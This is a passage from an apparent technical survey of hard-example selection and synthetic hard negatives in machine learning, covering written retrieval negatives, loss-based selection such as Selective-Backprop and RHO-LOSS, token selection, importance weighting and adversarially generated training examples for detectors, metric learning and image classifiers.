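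Mined negatives work less well when a question takes reasoning to answer. Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIR*, worked on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions average 194 tokens (word pieces), against about 20 in MS MARCO. The useful document might be a textbook section on the method rather than a direct answer. Existing retrievers do badly on such questions, so their top results are poor negatives. Many documents may also be somewhat helpful, so mined negatives are often not true negatives. Shao and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write both the questions and the negatives. When the model wrote the two together, the negatives were short and easy, so they asked for the negative separately, after showing the model the question and its correct document.

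Shao and colleagues' retriever scored 24.4 on BRIGHT (nDCG@10, out of 100), against 19.6 for the same model trained only on public data. The new training data had longer and harder questions as well as written negatives, and one comparison suggests that the questions mattered more. When they replaced the hard questions with easy ones but wrote negatives in the same way, the score was 22.3, lower than the 23.2 they got by leaving the hard questions out without replacing them.

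*Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison so far, changing only the negatives. It uses 1.4 million training pairs in four subsets: real medical data, synthetic medical data, web search questions from MS MARCO, and general language tasks. For each pair, GPT-5 used the question, the correct passage and the existing mined negative to write a new passage that kept the topic and wording but did not answer the question.

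Khattab and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models on each subset, once with mined negatives and once with written ones, and tested them on seven medical and five general search tasks. They also merged the four versions of each model into one by adding up the changes training made to their weights. The table gives average nDCG@10 over the 12 tasks.

| Model | Separate, mined | Separate, written | Merged, mined | Merged, written |
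|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.551 | 0.574 | 0.607 | 0.605 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.549 | 0.560 | 0.614 | 0.589 |
| Phi-4, 3.8 billion | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.653 |

Written negatives improved the separate versions of the three smaller models by 2.0% to 4.2%, but made that of the largest slightly worse. Khattab and colleagues suggest that small models are more sensitive to the quality of their negatives. But each size is a different model family, and each result comes from a single training run.

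Results also varied widely between subsets. Phi-4's whole average gain came from the web search subset, where written negatives raised its score from 0.497 to 0.591. They lowered its score on the other three subsets. Mistral's score on the web search subset fell from 0.610 to 0.571. Across the 16 combinations of model and subset, written negatives gave higher scores in ten and lower scores in six.

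Better labels probably explain part of the difference from Sinha's result. Two other language models checked a sample of GPT-5's negatives and judged 95% to 96% of them to be on topic but not correct answers. The negatives' average similarity to the question was 0.56, close to 0.54 for mined negatives and well below 0.73 for correct passages. In Sinha's study, the generated passages were very close to the correct ones. Khattab and colleagues also started from larger models and trained on far more data.

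After merging, mined negatives scored higher than written ones for all four models, though by only 0.002 for the smallest model. Choosing the better kind for each model and subset before merging gave the highest score of the three approaches for Gemma (0.617), Phi-4 (0.634) and Mistral (0.668). These scores are only 0.001 to 0.009 higher than those from mined negatives alone, so another training run could reverse the order.

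## 2015 to 2023: choosing high-loss examples in ordinary classification

Ordinary classification datasets lack the almost unlimited supply of mostly useless negatives that object detectors and text retrievers draw on. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images spread evenly over ten classes. A random batch of 128 therefore holds about 13 images of each class, with no background class outnumbering the rest.

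Easy examples still waste training time, so classification researchers mostly looked for ways to speed up training by skipping examples the model had already learned, without losing accuracy.

### Ranking examples by their last known loss

Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, stored each example's most recently computed loss. They sorted the N examples from highest to lowest loss and drew the example at rank i with probability proportional to s^(−i/N), where s is the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. At s = 100, the hardest tenth of the data gets 37% of the draws and the easier half gets 9%. At s = 10⁸, the shares are 84% and 0.01%.

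Stored losses go out of date, especially for examples that the rule rarely draws. With s = 10⁸, training loss fell very quickly for about ten epochs and then stopped falling. Recomputing every loss once every two epochs largely fixed this, with a total overhead of about 20%.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method reached a given validation error up to five times faster than the baseline. The speedup was threefold after an automatic search had tuned the settings of both. In preliminary runs on CIFAR-10, the method beat drawing examples at random with replacement but did not beat shuffling, the usual practice of going through the whole dataset in random order. Shuffling is the harder baseline because drawing with replacement misses about 37% of the examples in each epoch.

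Loshchilov and Hutter's method did not correct the gradients for uneven sampling. When they added the correction on MNIST, validation accuracy fell in every case. Any gains there came from changing the objective rather than from reducing gradient noise.

### Sampling by gradient size, when it pays

Katharopoulos and Fleuret kept the correction but did not use stored losses. Their method draws a large batch of B candidates at random, runs a forward pass on them, and uses the output layer to compute the bound on each gradient. It then draws b examples with probabilities g_i proportional to that bound, and multiplies each gradient by 1/(B g_i).

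A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass on one example is one unit, an ordinary step on b examples takes 3b units, and a step that first selects those b examples from B candidates takes B + 3b. With 640 candidates and a batch of 128, the selective step takes 1,024 units and the ordinary step takes 384, so the selected batch must improve the model at least as much as 2.7 ordinary batches to make up for the extra computation.

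Katharopoulos and Fleuret measure the benefit of selection by τ, the factor by which an ordinary batch would have to grow to reduce the variance equally. Their formula simplifies to τ = B Σ g_i². If all the candidates have equal gradients, τ is 1 and selection has no benefit. If only a quarter of them have non-negligible gradients, and those are equal, τ is 4. In the example above, selection is therefore worthwhile once fewer than about three in eight candidates have non-negligible gradients. Early in training, nearly all of them do. The algorithm estimates τ from ordinary batches during training, without extra computation, and switches selection on when τ passes a threshold.

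Using the loss instead of the gradient bound is simpler but less exact. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* compares the two on the first 20,000 samples of several training runs. Samples with large gradients always had high losses, but on Penn Treebank, a text corpus, some words had high losses and tiny gradients because the recurrent network's activation function had saturated. Selecting such samples wastes computation but doesn't harm the model.

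### Selective-Backprop

Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, turned the idea into a filter that a programmer can add to existing training code. Selective-Backprop goes through the shuffled data in the usual way and handles each example as follows:

1. Run the example forward and compute its loss.
2. Find the loss's percentile among the most recent losses, as a number between 0 and 1.
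3. Keep the example with probability equal to the percentile raised to the power β.
4. When enough examples have accumulated to fill a batch, train on them.

With β = 2, an example at the 90th percentile of loss has an 81% chance of being selected, and one at the 30th has a 9% chance. On average the filter keeps 1/(β + 1) of the data, or a third at β = 2. The method does not correct the gradients for this selection, so hard examples have more influence than in ordinary training.

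Training frameworks make it hard to reuse the results of step 1, so the implementation runs the selected examples forward a second time. Each example takes one unit for selection, plus three if the filter keeps it. Keeping a third of the data therefore takes 2 units per example on average instead of 3, and keeping more than two thirds takes more computation than ordinary training. To reduce the computation spent on selection, Jiang and colleagues also tried a "stale" version that recomputes the losses only every third epoch.

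They measured how long each method took to get within a certain distance of ordinary training's final error. SVHN is a set of about 600,000 house-number digits from street photographs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary final error | Speed-up to 1.2 times that error | Speed-up to 1.4 times | Same, with stale losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.96% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 2.0 |
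| CIFAR-100 | 18.21% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 and 1.6 |
| SVHN | 1.72% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 and 5.0 |

The headline speed-up of 3.5 times comes from SVHN, the largest and probably the most repetitive of the three datasets. The filter kept a quarter of the data there, so each epoch took 1.75 units of computation per example instead of 3. That accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times, and the rest must come from reaching the target error in fewer epochs.

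These gains are only in speed. Given enough time, ordinary training reached a lower error than Selective-Backprop. Stricter selection sped up learning but raised the final error, by about 2.5 points when only a quarter of CIFAR-100 was kept. Jiang and colleagues also report beating Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method by up to 1.8 times, but the version they tested sampled by loss and left out the correction, unlike the published method.

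The gain shrinks on a larger task. *Selective Backprop*, part of the documentation for MosaicML's training library, reports that ordinary and selective training on ImageNet both reached 76.46% accuracy, but selective training took 5 hours 22 minutes instead of 5 hours 43 minutes, a saving of 6%. To limit harm to accuracy, MosaicML recommends starting selection midway through training, stopping it before the end, and mixing in occasional full batches.

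None of these comparisons shows that the choice of examples matters, since training on any third of the data would also be faster. In *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) added the missing control, a random subset of each batch. They tested five combinations of network and dataset, four with images and one with film reviews. Selecting by loss did not consistently beat the random subset, even when they tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight update) separately for each method. The random subset also needs less computation because it skips the selection pass, so it is the better choice when accuracy is equal.

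A more careful rule was meant to improve on selection by loss. It chooses the weighted subset whose combined last-layer gradient is closest to that of the whole batch. If a batch contains two near-copies of a hard image, the rule takes one and doubles its weight. The resulting subsets estimated the full gradient better than random ones and matched or beat selection by loss, but they did not consistently beat random selection.

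Balles and colleagues found that selecting examples by loss gave worse gradient estimates than selecting them at random, but Jiang and colleagues had found that the hardest examples in a batch give a gradient closer to the full batch's than a random subset does. Jiang and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients after the first epoch, whereas Balles and colleagues measured the distance between them in an untrained network. High-loss examples have large gradients, so their average can point the right way and still be much too large.

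### Wrong labels rise to the top

Mislabelled examples can make selection by loss worse than random selection, because they keep a high loss until the network memorises them. If 200 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled and all 200 are among the 500 with the highest loss, then 40% of those 500 are mislabelled.

The damage from wrong labels depends on how strict the selection is. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 1%, 10% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. At 1% and 10%, Selective-Backprop still trained faster than ordinary training and ended with about the same test error. At 20%, it fitted the wrong labels and ended with a higher test error than ordinary training.

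Mindermann and colleagues found that selecting by loss gave 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean labels but only 28% with 10% label noise. They drew 320 candidates at a time and kept the 32 with the highest loss. With 10% noise, about 32 of the candidates are mislabelled, so in the worst case every selected example is mislabelled. Selective-Backprop at β = 2 keeps more examples and selects them probabilistically. Even if the mislabelled examples have the highest 10% of losses, they make up only about 27% of its selection. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

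Balles and colleagues also found that 10% noise significantly hurt selection by loss. Their gradient-matching rule did better because an outlier's gradient poorly matches the batch average.

### RHO-LOSS

Mindermann and colleagues look for the example that would most reduce the loss on held-out data from the same source. They argue that earlier methods have the wrong aim, because reducing training loss quickly on noisy data means fitting the noise.

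Trying out every candidate would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the held-out set, and (x, y) a candidate. The log-probability that the model gives to the held-out labels after training on the candidate is

log p(H | D, (x, y)) = log p(H | D) + log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. A loss is a negative log-probability, so the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

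(loss of the current model on the candidate) − (loss on it of a model that has also trained on H)

The reducible holdout loss, or RHO-LOSS, is an example's current training loss minus its irreducible loss. The irreducible loss is the loss that remains on the example after a model has learned from held-out data.

Computing the second term exactly would mean retraining a model at every step, so the method makes three approximations. It uses ordinary networks instead of full Bayesian models, keeps the second model small, and trains it once, on H alone, before the main run starts. On a digit-recognition task, the resulting ranking of candidates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from the closest feasible version of the formula. Keeping the second model fixed helped on noisy data. With 20% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the main network reached 88.6% accuracy this way, compared with 86.1%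 when the second model was updated throughout training.

Four invented examples show what the subtraction does:

| Example | Current loss | Irreducible loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear dog, already learned | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| A dog labelled "cat" | 4.00 | 4.50 | −0.50 |
| A very unusual dog | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| An ordinary dog, not yet learned | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

Selection by loss would choose the mislabelled dog first and the unusual one second, whereas RHO-LOSS chooses the ordinary dog that the network has not yet learned. The mislabelled dog scores low because the small model never trained on it and so could not memorise the wrong label, and the held-out images give no evidence that such a dog is a cat. The unusual dog scores low because the held-out set contains few images like it, so learning it would do little to reduce the held-out loss.

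RHO-LOSS would not filter out a consistent labelling error, such as every husky labelled "wolf", because the error would appear in the held-out set too. The small model would learn it, and the huskies would look like good examples to train on. RHO-LOSS also under-selects rare kinds of example. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supply 80% of the images. RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random sampling did, while selection by loss chose more. Both effects suit a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, but could hurt accuracy on any other.

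The table gives final test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks trained on half the usual data because the other half was the held-out set. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10. "Noisy" means that 10% of the labels are random. The corrected column shows results for Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method.

| Dataset | Uniform | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Largest gradient, corrected | RHO-LOSS |
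|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 61 | 89 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 85 | 28 | 23 | 84 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 42 | 55 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 50 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | 80 | 36 | 50 | 82 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 78 | 16 | 16 | 79 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 64 | 70 | 72 |

Corrected sampling by gradient size performs similarly to uniform sampling even with noisy labels, because the correction scales down the gradients of oversampled examples. Without the correction, performance collapses when labels are noisy.

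On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS needed 2 epochs to reach the highest accuracy uniform sampling achieved in 50. The irreducible losses came from a small network trained on a tenth of the data, which had an accuracy of 62%. Counting the small network's training and all the scoring, RHO-LOSS used only 2.7 times less computation than uniform sampling to reach that highest accuracy.

The gains on clean data came partly from extra data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RHO-LOSS used the held-out half to train its small model, while uniform sampling never used that half. Mindermann and colleagues also tested a version without extra data, splitting the full training set in two and training a small model on each half to score the other. The gain on CIFAR-100 then fell from 7 points to 0.3 (68.1 against 67.8). The gain was 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CINIC-10.

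In that version, RHO-LOSS reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs, against 177 for uniform sampling. But each epoch takes about 4.3 times as much computation when scoring is included. On one machine, the method would have been slower, because its 47 epochs take about as much computation as 204 ordinary ones. It saves time only when spare machines can do the scoring, or on data as noisy as Clothing-1M.

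### Training for equal time

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested Selective-Backprop and RHO-LOSS on language-model pretraining, giving every method the same amount of time. They object to earlier work that counts epochs or steps when a step takes longer in one method than in another, or that compares methods partway through training.

The second habit, which is harder to spot, is comparing methods when only the faster one has reduced its learning rate. Training schedules reduce the learning rate towards the end, and the error usually reaches its lowest point only then. A method with faster epochs reaches these reductions in less time, so the baseline is measured while its learning rate is still high, although a shorter schedule might have brought it to the same error in the same time. Kaddour and colleagues found this problem in several published comparisons,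 including the one for Selective-Backprop. Jiang and colleagues had tried a second schedule with the reductions 20% earlier, and Selective-Backprop still gave most of the best trade-offs between time and error.

Kaddour and colleagues fixed the training budget at 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single graphics card and lowered the learning rate on a schedule that ended when the time ran out. They converted all running times to those of one reference machine. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. The table shows its average scores after fine-tuning on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks.

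| Method | GLUE, 6 h | 12 h | 24 h | SuperGLUE, 6 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| Selective-Backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 57.4 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 58.7 |

On GLUE, selection scored 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than ordinary training after 6 hours and about half a point lower after 24 hours, the latter within the variation between runs. SuperGLUE scores did not differ clearly at any training budget. Neither method achieved a lower validation loss than ordinary training after 12 hours on any of three text collections (web pages, books with Wikipedia, and a mixed set with code and mathematics).

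These results count the time RHO-LOSS spent scoring candidates but not the time spent training its small model, which had a separate six hours. When Kaddour and colleagues tuned the two methods, both did better with weaker selection. Selective-Backprop worked best with β = 1, and RHO-LOSS with two candidates for each selected example instead of ten.

To find out whether selection time alone explained the failure, they repeated the 12-hour test without counting that time, so that every method made the same number of updates. Selective-Backprop actually took 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, and RHO-LOSS, now back to ten candidates, took 5.3 times as long. Selective-Backprop still did not improve on the baseline. RHO-LOSS ended with a slightly lower validation loss but scored worse on GLUE than both of the others. Selection time therefore does not fully explain the failure, and the chosen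 passages were no more useful than random ones.

The experiment doesn't rule out gains in other settings. The model trained for less than one epoch, so it never repeated a passage it had already memorised, whereas the image networks trained on their data for dozens of epochs. Each example was also a 128-token passage, and averaging the loss over a passage probably hides most of the difference between its easy and hard words.

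### Why weights fade as a network fits its data

Selection without correction and reweighting both change how much each example counts. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton trained deep networks with much more weight on some classes than others. This shifted the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect faded over many epochs. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large network weights) and batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

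A two-example problem shows why. Put a negative example at 0 and a positive one at 1, and let the model score an input x by a(x − c). The boundary is at c, and a sets how confident the model is. For an example on the correct side, cross-entropy is close to e^(−m), where m is the size of the score. If the negative example has weight k, the total loss is about

k e^(−ac) + e^(−a(1−c))

For a fixed a, the best boundary is at c = ½ + log k/(2a). With k = 100, the boundary is at 0.73 when a = 10, at 0.52 when a = 100 and at 0.502 when a = 1,000. A larger a always allows a lower loss, so training keeps increasing a and the boundary drifts back to the midpoint, where it would be without the weight. A weight of 100 gives a fixed advantage of log 100 = 4.6 in the score, which matters less as the scores grow.

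Example weights lose their effect only if the network can classify every training example correctly. If some examples must stay wrong, their losses never vanish and the weights continue to affect training. Regularisation also preserves the effect, because it stops the network's outputs from growing until the losses vanish. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by Sagawa and colleagues, likewise found that training for the worst group substantially raised that group's accuracy only with a stronger penalty than usual or with early stopping.

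Wang, Chatterji and colleagues replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) that the loss function causes the problem, not the size of the network. They proposed losses that fall as a power of the score instead of exponentially. If the loss above were 1/m for examples on the correct side, the best boundary for k = 100 would be at 0.91 for every value of a, so growing confidence would not cancel the weight.

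Leaving examples out is another way around the problem. Deleting an example can move the final boundary even in a network that fits all its training data, because the boundary no longer has to classify that example correctly. In a 2020 study of why larger networks can do worse on minority groups, Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding part of the majority gave low error on the minority where giving the minority more weight had failed.

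The fading suggests that on clean data, a large network trained for long enough will reach much the same result with or without extra emphasis on hard examples. Any lasting gain would then be faster training. Language-model pretraining is different because the model usually sees most of its data about once and never comes close to fitting all of it.

### Selecting tokens

Language models predict each token of a text in turn, so each token has its own loss. *Rho-1* (2024), by Lin, Gou and colleagues, selects single tokens instead of whole passages. They tracked each token's loss while a model continued pretraining on mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low for about half the tokens, fell from high to low for only 26%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

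Lin, Gou and colleagues score each token by its excess loss, the current model's loss minus that of a reference model, and train only on the highest-scoring 60% to 70% of tokens. The formula is the same as in RHO-LOSS, but they trained the reference model on a small collection of carefully chosen mathematical text instead of a random sample of the training data. A token therefore scores highly if it is hard for the current model but easy for the reference model, which steers training towards text like that in the chosen collection rather than typical web pages.

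Selecting tokens also avoids most of the extra computation that made the earlier methods impractical. The model has to process the whole passage anyway, since later tokens depend on earlier ones, and this gives the loss for every token. Only the reference model's losses are extra, and a single pass over the data can supply them. Because the model still processes every token, leaving some out of the loss saves little computation.

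With 15 billion tokens of mathematical text, the method raised accuracy on nine mathematics tests by up to 30% over ordinary continued pretraining. After fine-tuning, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 51.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, matching another mathematical model that had trained on about 30 times as many tokens. With 80 billion tokens of general text, the average gain over 15 tests was 6.8%. The tests resemble the reference data more than the web pages, so these are gains on a chosen target, not on held-out web text. The comparison also does not separate the effect of hard tokens from that of a good reference collection.

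*Token Cleaning* (2025), by Pang and colleagues, treats uninformative tokens in fine-tuning data as a kind of label noise and scores each one by how much a model update changes its loss. Other methods pick training examples whose gradients point the same way as the gradient on a small validation set from the target task.

*Train on Validation (ToV)*, from 2026, makes a similar selection without computing a gradient for each candidate. It runs the model over the pool of possible training examples, fine-tunes it briefly on the validation set, runs it over the pool again, and keeps the examples whose predictions changed most. A first-order calculation suggests why the training and validation sets can swap roles. If g_i is the gradient on training example i, g_v the gradient on the validation set and η the step length, a small step on the validation set lowers the loss on example i by about η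 g_i·g_v, and a step on example i lowers the validation loss by the same amount. An example with a very high loss can still score near zero on this measure if what the model would learn from it is unrelated to the target task.

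## 2014 to 2022: hard samples made by an adversary

Some useful hard examples are so rare that a dataset doesn't contain them, so no search of it can find them. Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, note that COCO has more than 10,000 examples of cars. Many photographs show a car behind another car, but very few show one behind an air conditioner, and a larger dataset would still lack many such cases. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Adversarial Metric Learning*, describe a similar problem in similarity learning, where hard negatives are scarce and sometimes come from only a few people or products. Training on them therefore doesn't cover other confusing cases.

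One way round this is to use an adversary, meaning a network, an algorithm or a person that changes or writes examples to raise the current model's loss. The adversary has to work within limits, because the easiest way to raise the loss is to make the label wrong. If it painted the dog out of a photograph labelled "dog", the loss would be very high and the model would learn nothing useful.

### Hiding parts of objects from a detector

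Wang and colleagues added a network to Fast R-CNN that hides part of each object during training. Generating realistic pictures of rare occlusions would require examples of them to begin with, so the network works on features instead of pixels. After RoI pooling, an object is a small grid of feature vectors, 6 by 6 in the smallest detector they tested. The mask network chooses which cells of this grid to set to zero. Its loss is the negative of the detector's classification loss:

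L_A = −L_softmax(F(A(X)), C)

Here X is the object's features, A(X) the features after masking, F the detector's class prediction and C the true class. The mask network therefore succeeds when the detector fails. Training has three stages:

1. Train the detector alone for 10,000 steps.
2. For each object, blank out a 2-by-2 window at every position in turn and record which position raises the detector's loss most. Train the mask network for 10,000 steps to predict these windows.
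3. Train both networks together. The mask network scores every cell, and the method blanks a third of the cells, drawn at random from the higher-scoring half. The detector trains on the masked features with the label unchanged, while the mask network trains on the masks that sharply lowered the detector's score.

A second network rotates the features to imitate unusual poses. It splits the channels into four groups and rotates each by its own angle, up to 10 degrees. Without that limit, it could turn objects upside down, which is usually the hardest case. One of the two images in each batch stays unmodified so that the detector doesn't overfit to altered objects.

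The table compares ways of hiding cells on VOC 2007, using the smallest detector.

| Cells hidden | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Random cells | 57.3 |
| Worst window, found by search | 57.7 |
| Chosen by a mask network frozen after stage 2 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by a mask network that keeps training | 58.5 |

The first four rows are so close that another run might reorder them. The clearest gain came from a mask network that kept adapting to the detector. With the larger VGG16 network, hiding and rotation together raised mAP from 69.1 to 71.4 on VOC 2007 and from 66.4 to 69.0 on VOC 2012. On COCO, AP rose from 25.7 to 27.1.

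Wang and colleagues also compared their adversarial training with online hard example mining. Adversarial training scored higher on VOC 2007 (71.4 against 69.9) and lower on VOC 2012 (69.0 against 69.8). Mining started from a weaker Fast R-CNN and gained more, with 2.7 points against 2.3 on VOC 2007 and 4.1 against 2.6 on VOC 2012. Combining one detector of each kind gave 71.7 on VOC 2012, against 71.2 for two detectors trained with mining and 70.2 for two trained adversarially, so the methods may help with slightly different cases.

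Choosing hard object regions by loss had lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO by about three points, but hard objects made by an adversary were useful there. This is probably because they start as ordinary boxes and become hard through occlusion, whereas many mined regions are hard because the box is badly placed.

Hiding part of an object usually leaves its label correct, but the method does not check that enough of the object remains visible. The adversary sometimes hid the wheels of bicycles, and the resulting detector mistook a wheelchair for a bicycle.

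### Synthetic negatives in feature space

Duan and colleagues wanted to use the easy negatives that mining ignores. The letter W is an easy negative for the number 3, but turned on its side it looks very like one. Their generator is a small network that takes the features of an anchor item a, a positive p and a negative n, and outputs a synthetic negative ñ. It minimises

‖ñ − a‖² + λ₁‖ñ − n‖² + λ₂ max(0, D(ñ, a)² − D(p, a)² − α)

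where D is the distance in the learned embedding. The first term pulls the synthetic negative towards the anchor, and the second keeps it near the original negative, which is meant to preserve its label. The third is zero only when the embedding places the synthetic negative inside the margin α, where it still confuses the model. The generator and the embedding train together.

The second term is a weak safeguard. Duan and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, which makes the sum of the first two terms smallest halfway between the anchor and the negative. A point halfway between examples of two bird species may belong to neither species, and the third term can move it even closer to the anchor.

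Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Hardness-Aware Deep Metric Learning*, controlled both the difficulty and the label. They slide the negative along the straight line towards the anchor, to a distance of

λ d(a, n) + (1 − λ) d(a, p)

where d is the distance in the embedding and λ is between 0 and 1. If the positive is 0.8 from the anchor and the negative 1.4, the synthetic negative is at 1.1 when λ = 0.5 and at 0.95 when λ = 0.25. It never comes closer than the positive, so this is FaceNet's semi-hard rule applied to negatives that the method makes instead of finds. They set λ = e^(−c/J), where J is the average loss over the last epoch and c is a constant, so the negatives get harder as the loss falls. Early in training the embedding is still unreliable, and very hard negatives could push it in the wrong direction.

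A point on this line may still not belong to the negative's class, so a second network maps it back to the feature space before the embedding. That network trains with a loss for reconstructing the original features and a loss for a classifier that must still recognise the negative's class. When Zheng and colleagues removed the classification loss, performance on car models fell sharply. Moving the negatives closer to the anchor improved results up to a point, then made them worse.

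The table gives Recall@1 on classes that were absent from training. The N-pair loss compares each anchor with negatives from many classes at once.

| Method | CUB200 (birds) | CARS196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss | 35.9 | 45.1 | 53.9 |
| Triplet, semi-hard mining | 40.6 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| Triplet, Duan and colleagues | 37.6 | 60.6 | 58.1 |
| Triplet, Zheng and colleagues | 43.6 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
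| N-pair loss | 51.9 | 68.9 | 66.4 |
| N-pair, Duan and colleagues | 52.7 | 75.1 | 68.4 |
| N-pair, Zheng and colleagues | 53.7 | 79.1 | 68.7 |

Synthetic negatives improved results for every loss, but mining beat Duan and colleagues' generator on birds, and the two performed almost equally well on products. Zheng and colleagues suggest that generation helps most on small datasets, where there is less to mine. That fits the small gain on Online Products, but not the results for birds, which gained much less than cars despite having fewer training images.

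The baselines were also weak. Roth and colleagues later scored higher on all three datasets than any triplet result in the table, using the triplet loss with only random negatives. They used a different network and training set-up, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but some of the gain from synthetic negatives might disappear against a well-tuned baseline. *Globally Correlation-Aware Hard Negative Generation* (2024) continues this line of work. It mixes each anchor with several negatives, using a separate coefficient for each channel, and trains directly on the mixtures without a generator.

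Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2020), in *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, applied mixing to contrastive learning without labels. They built on MoCo-v2, which compares each image with a queue of thousands of stored embeddings from recent batches. As training progressed, fewer and fewer of these contributed noticeably to the loss. For each image, their method does the following:

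1. Rank the queue by similarity to the image and keep the hardest, for example the top 1,024.
2. Mix random pairs of these in random proportions and rescale each mixture to length one.
3. Mix others with the image's own embedding, always giving the image less than half the weight.

Mixing a negative with the image produces the hardest negatives. If a negative has a similarity of 0.6 to the image, a mixture with 40% of the image has a similarity of about 0.85. By the end of training, these mixtures were still harder than the hardest real negatives, while mixtures of two negatives no longer were. The extra computation is small, because the method only has to compare the image with the synthetic points. One good setting added 1,152 synthetic points to a queue of about 16,000.

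The benefit of mixing depended on the test. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.0%. On the full ImageNet, it brought no improvement. After 200 epochs, MoCo-v2 scored 67.9%, and the versions with mixing scored between 66.9% and 68.0%. Kalantidis and colleagues found clearer gains in transfer, when they fine-tuned the networks for object detection on PASCAL VOC. After 100 epochs of pretraining, mixing raised AP from 53.7 to 54.7. After 200 epochs, AP with mixing reached 57.5, more than the 56.8 that MoCo-v2 reached after 800, so the synthetic negatives also sped up learning.

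Nothing ensures that the synthetic negatives are true negatives. Kalantidis and colleagues checked them against ImageNet's class labels, which the method doesn't use, and found that about 8% contained at least one image from the same class as the image they were meant to differ from. When they used the labels to remove such false negatives from MoCo-v2, without any mixing, its accuracy on the 100-class subset rose from 78.0% to 81.8%. This improvement was almost four times as large as the one from adding hard negatives, but it requires labels.

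### Changing pixels to raise the loss

The best-known adversary changes the pixels of an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Training on such images means solving

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ is the model's weights, x an image, y its label, δ a change to the pixels and S the set of allowed changes. A common choice of S lets every pixel value move by at most ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximisation makes the hardest version of each image within this limit, and the outer minimisation trains on it.

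Tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because there are so many pixels. For a classifier that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, the worst change moves each value by ε in the direction that hurts the correct answer. This shifts the score by ε Σ|w_i|, where w_i are the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the weights average 0.01 in size, changing each value by 8/255 shifts the score by almost 1.

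For a deep network, the inner problem has no such formula. The fast gradient sign method, from 2014, takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random small change and takes several steps, cutting the change back to the allowed size after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies training on the resulting examples with a theorem that if the inner search has found the true maximum, a small step against the gradient computed there also lowers the whole objective. Deep networks violate one of the theorem's smoothness conditions, but training still worked reliably in the paper's experiments.

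Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that training on adversarial examples improved accuracy on ordinary images only when training data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. With more data, it gave lower accuracy on ordinary images than standard training did, which suggests that adversarial examples are not simply the most useful extra examples. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

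| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 |

In each row, the attacks are the same size as those used in training. An ordinary network scored 92.20% on clean images and 0.00% under the strongest attack. At 8/255, training on batches of half clean and half attacked images raised clean accuracy to 84.72%, still well below ordinary training, but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56%.

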